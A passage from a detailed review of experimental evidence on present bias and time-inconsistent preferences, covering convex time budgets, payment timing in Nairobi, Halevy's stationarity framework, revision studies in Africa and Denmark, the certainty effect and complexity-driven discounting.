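However, making the payments equal also made the early one less immediate. A student who chose money "today" had to wait for a cheque to reach a mailbox and then cash it. Andreoni and Sprenger acknowledged that present bias might occur only when a reward is available at once, and that a delay of a few hours could have hidden it.

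### The fungibility argument

A more fundamental objection applies even to cash in hand. Money is fungible, which means that a dollar from an experiment can replace any other dollar the participant has. Cubitt and Read (2005), in *Can intertemporal choice experiments elicit time preferences for consumption?*, examined what this implies for choices between dated payments. The argument has three premises:

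1. People care about when they consume things, not about when money arrives.
2. Outside the laboratory they can move spending between dates, by borrowing, by saving less or by using money they already have.
3. They take these opportunities into account when they answer the experimenter's questions.

An experimenter offers $16 today or $20 in five weeks to someone who has a β of 0.5, badly wants to spend $16 today, and can borrow at 20 per cent a year. This person should choose the $20, borrow $16 and spend it today. Five weeks later they will owe about $16.30, leaving them about $3.70 of the $20. If the experimenter offered less interest than their savings account, they should take the money today and save it if they want to wait.

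A person who reasons this way is engaging in arbitrage, profiting from the difference between two interest rates. Their choices depend on the rates available to them and not on β, so an experimenter would estimate their β at 1 no matter how present-biased they were about food or work. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016) make a related argument in *Measuring Time Preferences* that choices between payments directly measure the return a person requires on money, and that a researcher needs a further model to convert this into a discount on utility.

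People who have no savings and cannot borrow are an exception. The payment may determine what they can buy, so their choices could reflect their tastes. But they could also reflect a temporary shortage of cash, as in the earlier example of rent due this week.

### Do people use outside interest rates?

Someone engaging in arbitrage should nearly always choose a corner of the budget, putting all the money on the date that gives the better return. In the San Diego experiment, about 70 per cent of choices were at corners, and 36 of the 97 students chose only corners. Sprenger (2015), in *Judging Experimental Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency*, took this as a possible sign of arbitrage, but noted that a person with linear utility would also choose only corners, even without considering any outside rate.

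Other evidence from the same students counts against arbitrage. About 30 per cent of their choices divided the money between the dates, and students with credit cards or bank accounts divided it about as often as other students. In 1999 Maribeth Coller and Melonie Williams had tested the third premise more directly. They told participants about outside interest rates and explained how to exploit them, but the participants became only slightly more patient.

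In *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?*, Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues (2018) tried to make arbitrage as easy as possible. Narrow bracketing, the alternative, means considering each choice separately from the rest of one's finances. They recruited San Diego students with accounts at one bank and made every payment by instant electronic transfer, so payments due "today" arrived before the student left the laboratory. In some sessions, students decided when to receive up to $21. In others, they decided when to pay the laboratory up to $21, and other transfers made up the difference so both groups could end with the same total.

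Every participant had a savings account that paid interest. A student who thought only about interest should therefore have taken all the money early in the first task and postponed the whole payment in the second when the laboratory offered no interest. Among students receiving money, 75 per cent took it all early, but only 14 per cent of those paying postponed everything. Even when the laboratory offered 25 per cent or more for a four-week wait, students divided the money in 18 per cent of choices. Some groups first had to transfer $22 of their own money to the laboratory, which should have drawn attention to their real finances, but they were no more likely to put all the money on one date.

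Among the 118 students in the analysis, a third always made choices consistent with arbitrage. The share was 46 per cent in the version most like the 2012 experiment and 24 per cent in one of the versions where students paid. Some of these students may instead have had linear utility. Still, if nearly half the participants in a standard experiment choose as if they were comparing interest rates, they will pull the average β towards 1.

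Across all versions, Andreoni and colleagues found some present bias. At 10 per cent interest over four weeks, students wanted about $3 more of a possible $19 on the sooner date when that date was today. The effect was not significant in the version most like the 2012 experiment. It was largest among students who received $22 at the start and then chose when to pay money back, but that estimate was imprecise (p = 0.11). The evidence that the wording affected present bias is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it affected how much money students wanted early.

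A Kenyan experiment suggests that people's finances affect their answers but don't fully determine them. In *Intertemporal choice bracketing and the measurement of time preferences*, Alem, Loeser and Mahajan (2024) gave a large cash transfer to randomly selected participants, who then became more patient in choices between payments. Strictly narrow bracketers, who consider such choices in isolation from their other finances, would not have changed. But the participants also did not exploit differences between those choices and an equivalent savings product, which the fungibility argument says they should.

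### A four-hour delay in Nairobi

If most people do not arbitrage, the missing present bias in San Diego needs another explanation. In *How soon is now?*, Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020) tested whether the wait for the cheque was responsible. They recruited 494 adults from Kibera and Kawangware, two informal settlements in Nairobi, and paid them through M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile money service. The participants already had M-Pesa accounts, had received money from the same laboratory before, and could withdraw cash at a shop across the street.

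In one treatment, same-day payments arrived by the end of the morning session, usually while participants were completing a final survey. In the other, they arrived by six in the evening, at least four hours after the session. Payments on later dates came at the corresponding time of day, so the treatments differed only in the hour of payment. Each person made 48 choices with a budget of 400 or 600 shillings on the sooner date. These were substantial sums, since the median participant spent 146 shillings a day.

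| | Paid immediately | Paid at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| Share of budget taken sooner, if the sooner date was today | 47.7% | 43.6% |
| Share taken sooner, if it was two or four weeks away | 44.9% | 42.9% |
| Estimated β | 0.902 to 0.924 | 0.982 to 0.992 |

The estimates of β differed significantly between the treatments (p between 0.014 and 0.025), and those in the second range were not significantly different from 1. Both treatments used the same payment system, and 98 per cent of participants expected both payments to arrive on time, so distrust cannot easily explain the difference. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, also found that estimates for money vary with the delay before the "current" payment arrives.

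Balakrishnan and colleagues also checked whether arbitrage or shortages of cash affected people's choices. About 60 per cent of choices divided the money between the two dates, twice the proportion in San Diego. Some budgets at least doubled any money left for two to four weeks, which no ordinary investment would do. Yet among people with more than 1,000 shillings in the bank, only 14 per cent always left everything for the later date at those rates. People with and without such savings had similar values of β. Participants who expected to be shorter of cash on the later date did not shift money to that date.

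The result has some weaknesses. The gap in the raw shares is under three percentage points, and the proportion of individuals with an estimated β below 1 did not differ significantly between the two treatments (61 against 55 per cent). Balakrishnan and colleagues assigned the hour of payment to whole sessions, and held all the end-of-day sessions in 2016 but the immediate ones in both 2015 and 2016. Their estimates of δ are also so low that they imply a payment loses between 77 and 96 per cent of its value over a year, which is hard to reconcile with anyone keeping savings. They probably reflect more than a taste for earlier consumption.

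With those reservations, the experiment partly answers how long the present lasts. For money that people can spend at once, a delay of four hours seems to be enough for them to treat a payment as a future one. They may then have treated the same-day cheques in San Diego as future payments too, in which case β would have reduced the value of both payments in every choice by the same proportion.

### A fixed cost of waiting

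The beta-delta model makes the penalty for delay proportional to the reward. With β at 0.9, any delay takes $1 off a reward of $10 and $10 off a reward of $100. Benhabib, Bisin and Schotter (2009), in *Present-bias, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and fixed costs*, considered a penalty that stays the same whatever the size of the reward. In their simplest version, a sum y that arrives after t periods is worth

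δᵗy − b

today, where b is the fixed cost.

Suppose b is $4 and δ is 1. Someone offered $10 today or $11 tomorrow takes the $10, because the $11 is worth only $7. If both payments are a month away, the $4 comes off each and the person prefers the $11. A fixed cost therefore produces the same static reversal as β. But the same person would wait for $110 tomorrow rather than take $100 today, since the $110 is worth $106. Someone with a β of 0.8 would take today's payment in both cases.

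Benhabib and colleagues asked 27 students at New York University to name sums they would find equally attractive on two dates. The amounts ran from $10 to $100 and the delays from three days to six months, and a random draw gave the students a reason to answer truthfully. When the analysis allowed for only a fixed cost, that cost averaged about $4. When it allowed for both a fixed cost and β, the fixed cost stayed about the same, while β was above 1 for 16 students and never below 0.92.

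This is evidence against a proportional penalty, but the sample was small and somewhat awkward. In the session that produced these figures, seven students gave the highest permitted answer to all thirty questions. Benhabib and colleagues report that adjusting statistically for this limit made no notable difference. Students received immediate payments by cheque in the room and later payments through the campus mail. Collecting the mail and keeping track of a debt take about the same effort for $10 as for $100, so the $4 may partly reflect inconvenience.

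A fixed cost would help explain why people discount small sums more steeply than large ones, though $4 is too little to account for the difference in Thaler's survey. If his respondents had faced that cost, the annual discount rate on $15 would still be 115 per cent, about four times the rate on $3,000.

A fixed cost per payment also cannot explain the result from Nairobi. Participants there, as in San Diego, each received half of a fee on each date, so they all had to wait for a delayed payment whatever they chose. A fixed cost would therefore not have affected how they divided the rest. That is consistent with the β of about 1 in San Diego, but β was still about 0.9 with immediate payments in Nairobi.

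### What a null result for money shows

An experiment with money can test a model of consumption only under the assumptions that "today's" payment falls within the present, that people ignore outside interest rates, and that they spend the money, or enjoy receiving it, when it arrives. A β of 1 for money could mean that people are not present-biased or that one of these assumptions is false, and there is reason to doubt all three for the San Diego students.

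The null result counts against a narrower claim, that people put extra weight on any payment dated today. That extra weight largely disappears when both payments are reliable and equally convenient and the first is a few hours away. Price-list studies that handled payments less carefully may therefore overstate present bias. A null result would be stronger evidence against the model itself if it came from people who had no savings or credit and who spent an immediate payment as soon as they received it. The Nairobi participants fit this description better than the students did, and their choices did show present bias.

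But a β of 0.9 for money is also indirect evidence. It could come from people who spend what they receive within hours or from people who simply like being paid, and only the first case would be informative about consumption. Sprenger points out that estimates from money sometimes predict behavior outside the laboratory, including credit-card borrowing, so they probably capture some real difference between people.

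All these estimates of β also measure static reversals only, and Sprenger regards the field's reliance on such evidence as a critical shortcoming.

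## The same students asked twice: Halevy's classroom experiment

To find out whether static reversals turn into dynamic ones, a researcher has to question the same people on at least two days. Yoram Halevy did this with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. In *Time Consistency* (2015), he also showed exactly how the two kinds of reversal are related.

### Three properties, none of which can fail alone

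Write (x, t) for a payment of x on date t. The symbol ∼ₛ means that a person who compares two dated payments on day s finds them equally good. The three properties then say that the following hold for all amounts and dates:

- **Stationarity:** (x, t) ∼ₛ (y, u) exactly when (x, t + k) ∼ₛ (y, u + k). Both payments move by k days, but the day of evaluation stays the same.
- **Time invariance:** (x, t) ∼ₛ (y, u) exactly when (x, t + k) ∼ₛ₊ₖ (y, u + k). The payments and the day of evaluation all move by k days.
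- **Time consistency:** (x, t) ∼ₛ (y, u) exactly when (x, t) ∼ₛ₊ₖ (y, u). Only the day of evaluation moves.

Any two of these properties imply the third. To see why, consider three statements about one person:

A. (x, t) ∼ₛ (y, u)

B. (x, t + k) ∼ₛ (y, u + k)

C. (x, t + k) ∼ₛ₊ₖ (y, u + k)

Stationarity means that A and B are either both true or both false. Time invariance means the same for A and C, and time consistency means the same for B and C. A person who satisfies stationarity and time invariance is therefore time consistent, because B and C both match A and so match each other. Any other two of these properties imply the third in the same way.

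It follows that nobody can violate just one of the properties. A person can, however, satisfy just one:

- Every Sunday, someone plans to get up early the next Saturday, and every Saturday they stay in bed. Their preferences depend only on how far away Saturday is, so they satisfy time invariance but not stationarity or time consistency.
- Someone who likes wine occasionally wants a glass tonight but not in ten days, because they will have had some the evening before. When the day comes, they still don't want any. They are time consistent, but they violate stationarity and time invariance.
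- In May, someone would wait a week for an extra $5, whether the week began now or in June. In June their car breaks down, and they take the smaller sum at once. Their choices in May were stationary, but they violate time invariance and time consistency.

The beta-delta model with a fixed β and δ satisfies time invariance, so within the model a static reversal does imply a dynamic one.

The wine example comes from a 2017 blog post, *Time consistency and stationarity*, which also criticises Halevy's framework. The wine drinker violates time invariance even though their tastes stay the same, because the surrounding days differ. According to the post, Halevy tacitly assumes that the value of a payment does not depend on what comes before and after it. If so, a violation of time invariance may reflect a change in someone's circumstances rather than their tastes. Halevy's classification still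 describes people's choices correctly, and he says he is not trying to identify their causes.

### Lists in a weekly tutorial

Halevy's students had to attend a tutorial every week, so they could collect a later payment without an extra trip. In week 0, each student filled in a near list and a far list. The near list had twelve choices between $100 immediately and a sum from $99 to $110 a week later. The far list had the same choices, but with payment in four or five weeks. In week 4, the students filled in a repeat list, again choosing between $100 immediately and another sum a week later. The repeat list had the same payment dates as the far list and the same delays as the near list. The students also completed three more lists with amounts a tenth as large. Halevy paid a few students in each tutorial according to the $100 lists and the rest according to the $10 lists.

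A student who prefers $100 now to $103 next week, but would wait for $104, has a switching point of $104. N, F and R are a student's switching points on the near, far and repeat lists. Stationarity requires N = F, time invariance requires N = R, and time consistency requires F = R. A student with a stable β below 1 should have F < N and R = N.

In the main experiment, students knew they would choose again and that a coin toss would decide whether the far list or the repeat list counted. A cautious student might have tried to give the same answers on both lists so that the toss would not matter, and so have looked time consistent. Halevy made this harder by not showing students their earlier answers. He also ran a robustness treatment with other students, in which he did not mention the second choice in advance, waited five weeks, and paid according to the repeat list alone. After he excluded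 students who missed the second session or gave unusable answers, 117 remained in the main experiment and 59 in the robustness treatment.

The $100 lists gave these results:

| Properties satisfied | Switching points | Main experiment | Robustness treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | N = F = R | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) |
| Only time invariance | N = R, F different | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| Only stationarity | N = F, R different | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) |
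| Only time consistency | F = R, N different | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) |
| None | All different | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) |

Halevy concludes that about half of the time-inconsistent students had stationary preferences, which is a little high for the larger sums. On the $100 lists in the main experiment, 25 of the 61 inconsistent students (41 per cent) had stationary preferences, meaning that their near and far lists matched in week 0. The share was 35 per cent in the robustness treatment. These shares rise to 51 and 38 per cent if differences of $1 are ignored, which is reasonable because a student who is indifferent on one line could choose either option. On the $10 lists, the share was between 37 and 64 per cent.

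Few students behaved as the beta-delta model predicts. Only three in the main experiment and five in the robustness treatment had an F below N and an R equal to N. Halevy's counts also include some students whose N and R differed but were both above F. Even with these, the totals were at most 14 of 117 and 12 of 59.

The experiment also puts a rough upper limit on how strong the students' present bias over money could have been. A student with linear utility and a β of 0.9 would value $110 next week at no more than $99 now. This student would refuse every later payment on the near and repeat lists but might accept some on the far list. Only one student in the main experiment showed this pattern.

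Careless answers could account for some of the inconsistency. One slip on the repeat list is enough to make a consistent student appear to satisfy only stationarity. But if slips were equally common on all three lists, the three groups that satisfy only one property should be about the same size. In the main experiment, the group that satisfied only stationarity was the largest of the three, and 18 of its 25 members had become less patient. The average switching point for an immediate $100 also rose, from $103.68 in week 0 to $104.92 in week 4 (p < 0.001). Some students' circumstances or tastes therefore probably changed. But students filled in the near and far lists in one sitting, and some may have matched their answers out of habit, which would exaggerate how many had stationary preferences.

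### Distrust and shortages of cash

Halevy proposes two reasons why students' preferences might vary over time. One is implicit risk, the chance that a promised payment will not arrive. As with the price lists described earlier, distrust can make a student less patient on the near list than on the far one. By week 4 the experimenter has paid out as promised, so the student trusts the offer of money next week and makes the choice they had planned. This student shows a static reversal but is time consistent. Someone who expects to miss tutorials towards the end of term would be less patient on the far list than on the near one, and would also stick to their plan if that expectation proved right. Of the 15 students who satisfied only time consistency, eight were more patient on the far list and seven were less patient.

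A smaller 2009 trial, reported in Halevy's *Supplement to "Time Consistency"* (2015), weakly supports the role of trust. Half the students started a week after the others. Four of the 28 in the first group, but none of the 30 in the second, satisfied only time consistency. Halevy suspected that trust had grown during the trial, so he posted the consent form online before the main experiment. The difference between the groups then largely disappeared (6 of 43 against 9 of 74), but the trial was so small that the original difference may have been due to chance.

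Halevy's other explanation is a changing need for cash. Twenty-five students in the main experiment refused every later payment on the near or the repeat $100 list, as someone short of money might. Only four of them satisfied time invariance, so their extreme impatience was mostly temporary. These 25 students made 18 of the 37 dynamic reversals towards the present. But Halevy did not measure how much cash students had, and his explanation does not cover everyone. Of the remaining 92 students, 41 were time inconsistent, and 15 of those had stationary preferences.

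### Farmers in Nigeria and Malawi

Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017), in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, collected the financial data that Halevy lacked. They worked with farming households in Kwara State, Nigeria. Interviewers were already visiting these households every week to ask about health and money. Each participant divided ten vouchers between tomorrow and a month from now, and ten between two and three months from now. Two months later, the interviewers unexpectedly let 240 of them divide the second set again. The vouchers were worth up to about three days' pay.

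The results were close to Halevy's. About 37 per cent of participants satisfied all three properties, and 44 per cent were time inconsistent. Slightly under half of the inconsistent participants had made stationary choices in the first round. Only 10 per cent of all participants showed both a static and a dynamic reversal towards the present.

Janssens and colleagues explain how a change in wealth can look like present bias even when β is 1. Suppose someone has to divide $20 between two dates, earns no interest for waiting, and does not discount the future. They expect to have $10 of other money to spend on each date, so they put $10 of the $20 on each. Just before the earlier date, an unexpected bill reduces their other money for that date to $4. To spend the same amount on both dates, they now take $13 on the earlier date and $7 on the later one. This is a dynamic reversal towards the present.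 If they had known about the bill from the start, they would have planned to take the $13. They would then have been time consistent but would have shown a static reversal, since they would have divided an earlier pair of payments equally.

The reasoning applies only to people who cannot easily borrow or save. Janssens and colleagues identified participants who had little access to informal credit and had lost more than 80 per cent of their wealth between the rounds. In this group, 47 per cent showed a dynamic reversal towards the present without a matching static one, compared with 18 per cent of the others. This is better evidence for the role of cash than Halevy's, although the losses were not randomly assigned. Their experiment is less useful as a test of β, because the earliest payment was always a day away. If the present lasts only a few hours, β would have applied to both payments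 in every choice.

Giné, Goldberg and colleagues (2016), in *Revising Commitments*, used a similar design with married couples who grew tobacco in Malawi. Participants divided 2,000 kwacha, about a month's wages, between payments 61 and 91 days away. The researchers revisited 661 of them unexpectedly, between two and sixteen days before the earlier payment, showed them their original choice, and let them change it. Of those revisited, 65 per cent changed their choice. Among these, 52 per cent moved money to the earlier date and 48 per cent to the later one, but the moves to the earlier date tended to be larger.

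This near balance suggests that most revisions had little to do with present bias, but two findings indicate that some did. People who had shown more static reversals towards the present in the first interview moved more money to the earlier date. People whom the researchers had randomly chosen to revisit within six days of the payment also moved more, by about 125 kwacha on average.

Random answers could have produced the link between the two kinds of reversal. Someone who answers at random will sometimes put very little on the earlier date in the far choice, which makes them look present-biased. When asked again, they will probably put more on that date. Giné and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring static reversals only from choices that participants did not later revise. They also found that the link held only among people whose responses to interest rates gave no sign that they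 expected their need for money to change between the near and far dates.

The effect of the revisit date does not depend on such measures, because the researchers assigned it at random. But the effect fits beta-delta only if the present lasts for several days. In the Nairobi experiment, a delay of four hours removed most of the present bias. If the same was true in Malawi, people should not have revised their choices days before the payment. Hyperbolic discounting, in which impatience rises gradually as the date approaches, fits this result better.

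### A national sample in Denmark

Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2024), in *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark*, studied a broader group than students or farmers. They tested 413 adults drawn from the Danish civil register in 2009 and 182 of them again in 2010. Participants chose between 1,500 or 3,000 kroner, paid either immediately or in 30 days, and a larger sum paid between two weeks and a year after that. They also chose between lotteries, and the researchers used those choices to estimate the curvature of utility.

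The average β was 1.002 in 2009 and 0.989 in 2010, while the average annual discount rate fell from 10.9 to 7.5 per cent. Harrison and colleagues could not reject stationarity in 2009, but they rejected both time invariance and time consistency. They estimate that about 32 per cent of Danes are time consistent, even allowing for small changes in the parameters.

Someone with the average parameters would have been less patient in 2010 than they had planned in 2009 for short waits, but more patient for long ones. In 2009 they would have planned to value a krone paid a month after the second interview at 0.991 of one paid on the day of that interview, but in 2010 they valued it at 0.983. For a wait of a year, the planned value was 0.90 and the actual value was 0.92. The planned and actual values are equal at a wait of about four months.

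These conclusions depend heavily on the statistical model. Harrison and colleagues used the estimated parameters to infer what people would have chosen, rather than asking them about the same calendar dates twice. They also adjusted for who agreed to take part and to return. Without that adjustment, β is 0.998 in 2009 and 0.997 in 2010, and the evidence against time invariance is borderline (p = 0.051), though they still reject time consistency. With a more standard theory of choice between lotteries, they no longer reject time consistency (p = 0.37).

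Other studies have found more stable preferences. Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger questioned low- and middle-income taxpayers in Boston twice and, as Janssens and colleagues report, found no more change than random error would produce.

### Twenty minutes of noise

Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice Reversal without Temptation*, designed an experiment in which present bias could not cause a reversal. Students at the University of Bologna had to attend three sessions, two weeks apart, and listen to 20 minutes of unpleasant noise at one of them. In the first session, they ranked the three dates. At the second session, those who had not yet heard the noise chose again between that day and the last session. A dice roll with odds favouring each student's preferred date decided when they listened.

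Someone who discounts the future, whether exponentially or with a β below 1, should want to put off a fixed unpleasant task for as long as possible, so they should rank the last session first and not change their mind. But of the 161 students who completed the experiment, about two-thirds wanted to listen immediately, and only 11 ranked the dates from latest to earliest. Among the 90 who made both sets of choices, 41 per cent showed a static reversal, 22 per cent a dynamic one, and 39 per cent violated time invariance.

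Students may have wanted to listen early because they dreaded the noise, but steady dread would not make them change their minds. Casari and Dragone think uncertainty is a more likely cause of the reversals. Students cannot know how tired or busy they will be in two weeks, and may change their ranking when they find out. In line with this, 38 per cent of the students asked were willing to pay for the right to change their ranking later.

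Their dynamic reversals also didn't clearly favour delay. Thirteen students who had preferred the second session to the third later wanted to wait, while seven switched in the other direction. But far more students had initially preferred the second session, so the thirteen were only 18 per cent of those who could have switched towards waiting, while the seven were 39 per cent of those who could have switched the other way. If a fifth of people change their minds about a task for reasons unrelated to present bias, a simple count of reversals is poor evidence for beta-delta.

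### Estimating β from a single session

The San Diego and Nairobi experiments estimated β from choices that people made on one day. Those people's preferences must be time invariant for such an estimate to predict whether they will abandon a plan, and most of Halevy's students violated that condition.

In Halevy's main experiment, 22 students showed a static reversal towards the present. Judged by their week 0 lists alone, all of them would be classified as present-biased, but eight later made exactly the choices they had planned. Of the 37 students who later switched towards the present, 18 had shown no reversal of any kind in week 0. Something other than β must have changed for those 18, because a stable β below 1 would have affected their near list in week 0 too.

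Estimates for individuals are especially unreliable. In Denmark, the correlation between individuals' estimated β in 2009 and in 2010 was only 0.27. Averages are more reliable because one person's unexpected bill may offset another's windfall, but averaging does not remove changes that affect everyone at once, such as approaching exams or the months before a harvest. Changes in circumstances can also cause a dynamic reversal, so a reversal is weak evidence for β if the researcher has only the far and repeat choices. If the researcher also has the near choice, they can check whether a person who abandoned a plan was already more impatient about immediate rewards when they made it. Later experiments have used such revision designs with work and food, where changes in tastes cause a similar problem.

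## Reversals produced by risk and by difficult calculation

Halevy and later researchers found many reversals that changes in people's circumstances could explain. People whose circumstances stay the same and whose β is 1 could also reverse their choices. They might favor immediate rewards because those rewards are certain, rather than because they come sooner. They might also find delays hard to evaluate and make mistakes that resemble present bias.

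### A certain present and an uncertain future

A future reward can always fall through, because the payer may forget or the recipient may die. A constant risk does not cause reversals if people follow expected utility theory, which multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability. Suppose a reward has a 20 per cent chance each day of falling through. A choice between $3 now and $4 tomorrow is then a choice between a certain $3 and an 80 per cent chance of $4. If both rewards are three days further off, the chances are about 51 and 41 per cent. The second chance is still 0.8 times the first, so a person who follows the theory chooses the same way both times, and the daily chance that the reward does not fall through has the same effect as δ.

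Many people don't choose this way. The economist Maurice Allais pointed out in 1953 that people give extra weight to certain outcomes, a pattern called the certainty effect. Someone might take $3 for certain over an 80 per cent chance of $4, but prefer a 40 per cent chance of $4 to a 50 per cent chance of $3. If this person also regards future rewards as risky, they will take $3 today over $4 tomorrow, yet plan to wait for the $4 when both rewards are days away.

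As Andreoni and Sprenger note, Halevy showed in 2008 that hyperbolic discounting can be restated as a way of weighting probabilities. In a simple case, a person multiplies the weight on every uncertain outcome by 0.8 and gives outcomes that are certain their full weight. If only the present is certain, this person's choices fit the beta-delta formula with a β of 0.8.

An experimenter can separate the two explanations by making the immediate reward uncertain too. If each reward has a 50 per cent chance of being delivered, both values halve, so a person with a β below 1 should favor the immediate reward as much as before. If the person favored the immediate reward because it was certain, that preference should weaken.

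In 1995, Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma offered participants a choice between a sum of money and a sum 10 per cent larger four weeks later. Reddinger (2025) reports in *Temptation* that 82 per cent preferred the smaller sum when it was immediate, but only 37 per cent did when it was 26 weeks away. When participants had only a 50 per cent chance of receiving whichever sum they chose, those shares were 39 and 33 per cent. A fixed β cannot explain why the risk removed most of the extra demand for immediate money but hardly affected choices between the distant dates.

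However, the money was hypothetical. Bethany Weber and Gretchen Chapman confirmed the result in 2005, also without real payments. Manel Baucells and Franz Heukamp found a similar effect in 2010, but paid out on only three of 3,757 choices.

### Certain and uncertain cheques

Andreoni and Sprenger tested the certainty effect with larger incentives in their second 2012 paper. In April 2009, 80 students at the University of California, San Diego, divided money between two dates in convex time budgets. The sooner payment was always a week away, so β would have applied equally to both payments. Andreoni and Sprenger varied the chance that each payment would be sent, and settled the outcome by rolling a ten-sided die as soon as the students finished choosing.

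In one condition, the sooner payment was certain and the later one had an 80 per cent chance. In another, the chances were 50 and 40 per cent. Expected utility theory predicts that students would divide their budget the same way in both, but they put about 15 percentage points more of it on the sooner payment when that payment was certain. When Andreoni and Sprenger made the later payment the more likely one, students put about 16 points more on it when it was certain than when it was not. When neither payment was certain, choices were close to what the theory predicts.

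However, the students may have been insuring themselves rather than favoring certainty. Separate rolls of the die decided the two payments. When the sooner payment had a 50 per cent chance of being made and the later one a 40 per cent chance, a student who put all the tokens on the sooner date had a 50 per cent chance of earning nothing from them. Dividing the tokens reduced that chance to 30 per cent. A student with one certain payment could avoid the risk entirely by putting all the tokens on it.

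In a 2015 comment on Andreoni and Sprenger, Stephen Cheung found that the difference between certain and risky choices halved when a single lottery decided both payments. The difference disappeared when participants chose from price lists instead of dividing a budget. This is a problem for the certainty explanation, because many studies that report present bias over money used price lists.

Bin Miao and Songfa Zhong, also commenting on Andreoni and Sprenger in 2015, concluded that people's attitude to risk differs from their attitude to uneven payments over time, and that this difference explains the choices better than a preference for certainty. Another comment, *Risk preferences may be time preferences*, argues that the results fit expected utility theory after all if one distinguishes receiving money from consuming what it buys. Andreoni and Sprenger replied that their critics' work reinforced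 their main points, including that researchers can mistake the effects of payment risk for present bias.

### Work that is certain and immediate

Reddinger studied certainty using unpleasant work instead of money. In October 2019, workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, agreed to count the zeros in 16-digit strings. On a Monday, each worker divided 360 of these tasks between that Wednesday and the following one. They chose again on the first Wednesday, just before starting work. The main analysis covers the 180 people who completed all three sessions.

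Workers made each choice at five exchange rates between the two days. At the main rate, a worker who postponed everything would do 288 tasks in the second week instead of 360 in the first. A present-biased worker would postpone more when choosing on Wednesday than on Monday.

Experimenters usually collect many choices and carry out one at random. In Reddinger's baseline group, each of the ten choices had a 10 per cent chance of counting. A second group knew from the start that only choices at the main rate could count. A third learned, before choosing on Wednesday, which day's choices would count. A fourth had both pieces of information, so workers in it who learned that Wednesday's choice would count knew that it was certain to take effect immediately.

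| What workers knew when choosing on Wednesday | Chance that the choice would count | Estimated β (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the rate nor the day | 10% | 0.895 (0.058) |
| The day | 20% | 0.775 (0.128) |
| The rate | 50% | 0.336 (0.213) |
| Both | 100% | 0.281 (0.190) |

The baseline estimate is close to the 0.89 from a similar experiment at Berkeley, which the next section describes. The estimate with full certainty is far lower, and the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001).

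The experiment supports the prediction that people will put off planned work once it becomes immediate. But it is evidence against a β that stays the same regardless of the chance that a choice will count. In the beta-delta model, that chance should not affect how a person divides the work, because it applies equally to the work on both Wednesdays. If Reddinger's estimates are right, experiments that carry out one choice at random greatly understate present bias in decisions that are certain to count.

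It is less clear that certainty itself made the difference. The certainty effect is a jump in the weight people give an outcome when it goes from likely to sure, so β should fall sharply between the 50 and 100 per cent groups. But those two estimates are almost the same (p = 0.73). The large fall is between the 20 per cent group, which did not know the exchange rate, and the 50 per cent group, which did. Workers may have thought harder about a single choice with a good chance of counting than about five choices that each had a small chance.

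The result also fits poorly with the San Diego experiment. Each choice there had only a 1 in 84 chance of counting, yet students responded strongly when one payment was certain. They seem to have treated each choice as if it were the only one. If Reddinger's baseline workers had done the same, the random draw would not have weakened their present bias. Unlike the San Diego experiment, Reddinger's showed participants the odds that a choice would count, which may have made those odds harder to ignore.

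The size of the effect is also uncertain. Workers who knew the rate made at most two usable choices each, so Reddinger had to take δ and the shape of the cost of effort from the baseline group. An earlier draft on the same experiment, *Temptation* (Reddinger, 2024), reported a β of 0.581 with full certainty and 1.009 in the baseline group. Certainty lowers β in both versions, but the amount evidently depends on the statistical analysis.

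### Discounting without any delay

*Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) proposes that much apparent hyperbolic discounting is error. To decide what $50 in a year is worth today, a person has to combine an amount with a delay, and may do so badly. Enke and colleagues tested this with a task that requires a similar calculation but involves no waiting.

One such item is "$50 shrunk 12 times". Each shrinking leaves 96 per cent of the previous amount, and the participant is entitled to the result immediately. The option is therefore worth

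$50 × 0.96¹² = $30.64.

In each row of a list, the participant chooses between this option and a plain sum of money, which falls by $2 from row to row. Someone who calculates correctly chooses $32 over the option but the option over $30, however patient they are. The corresponding item in the ordinary task is $50 in 12 months.

Enke and colleagues recruited 500 people through the online research platform Prolific. Everyone did both tasks in random order, but the main comparison uses only each person's first task. In that task, 254 people chose between delayed payments and 246 chose between shrunken ones. The delayed payments were hypothetical, with waits of up to seven years, while choices between shrunken payments could earn participants a real bonus.

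People undervalued money that had shrunk only a few times and overvalued money that had shrunk many times. Their answers about delays followed much the same pattern. Enke and colleagues measured annual discounting as the share of its value that a payment loses per year of waiting, and counted 12 shrinkings as a year. With each additional year, annual discounting fell by five to six percentage points in the delay task and by about five in the task without delay.

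When Enke and colleagues fitted the beta-delta formula to answers to the questions that involved no delay, they recovered the correct δ of 0.96 but also obtained a β of 0.85. These answers could not reflect present bias, since both options paid immediately.

People who valued shrunken payments highly also tended to value delayed ones highly (a correlation of 0.34), which suggests that the similar answers in the two tasks may share a cause. The correlation might partly reflect a habit, such as switching near the middle of every list, but that would still be a shortcut of the kind Enke and colleagues have in mind, not a preference about time.

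In another experiment, Enke and colleagues showed 645 people lists of hypothetical payments and asked after each list how sure they were of their valuation. The estimated β was 0.87 for answers that people were fully sure about and 0.72 for the rest. Another 500 people chose between food-delivery vouchers, some of which they actually received and could use only within a particular week. For them, the corresponding estimates were 0.95 and 0.85.

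Enke and colleagues compare answers with and without signs of error, and attribute at least 90 per cent of the decline in impatience to mistakes. That figure is probably too precise, because people who are sure of their answers may differ from others in many ways, and even they gave answers about hypothetical money that implied a β well below 1.

In a more direct test, Enke and colleagues made the task harder for 302 other people. They wrote either the amounts or the dates as arithmetic, so that $40 became $(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12, and imposed a 25-second limit. Annual discounting then fell more steeply as the wait grew longer. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the arithmetic from that of the time limit.

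### Splitting an interval

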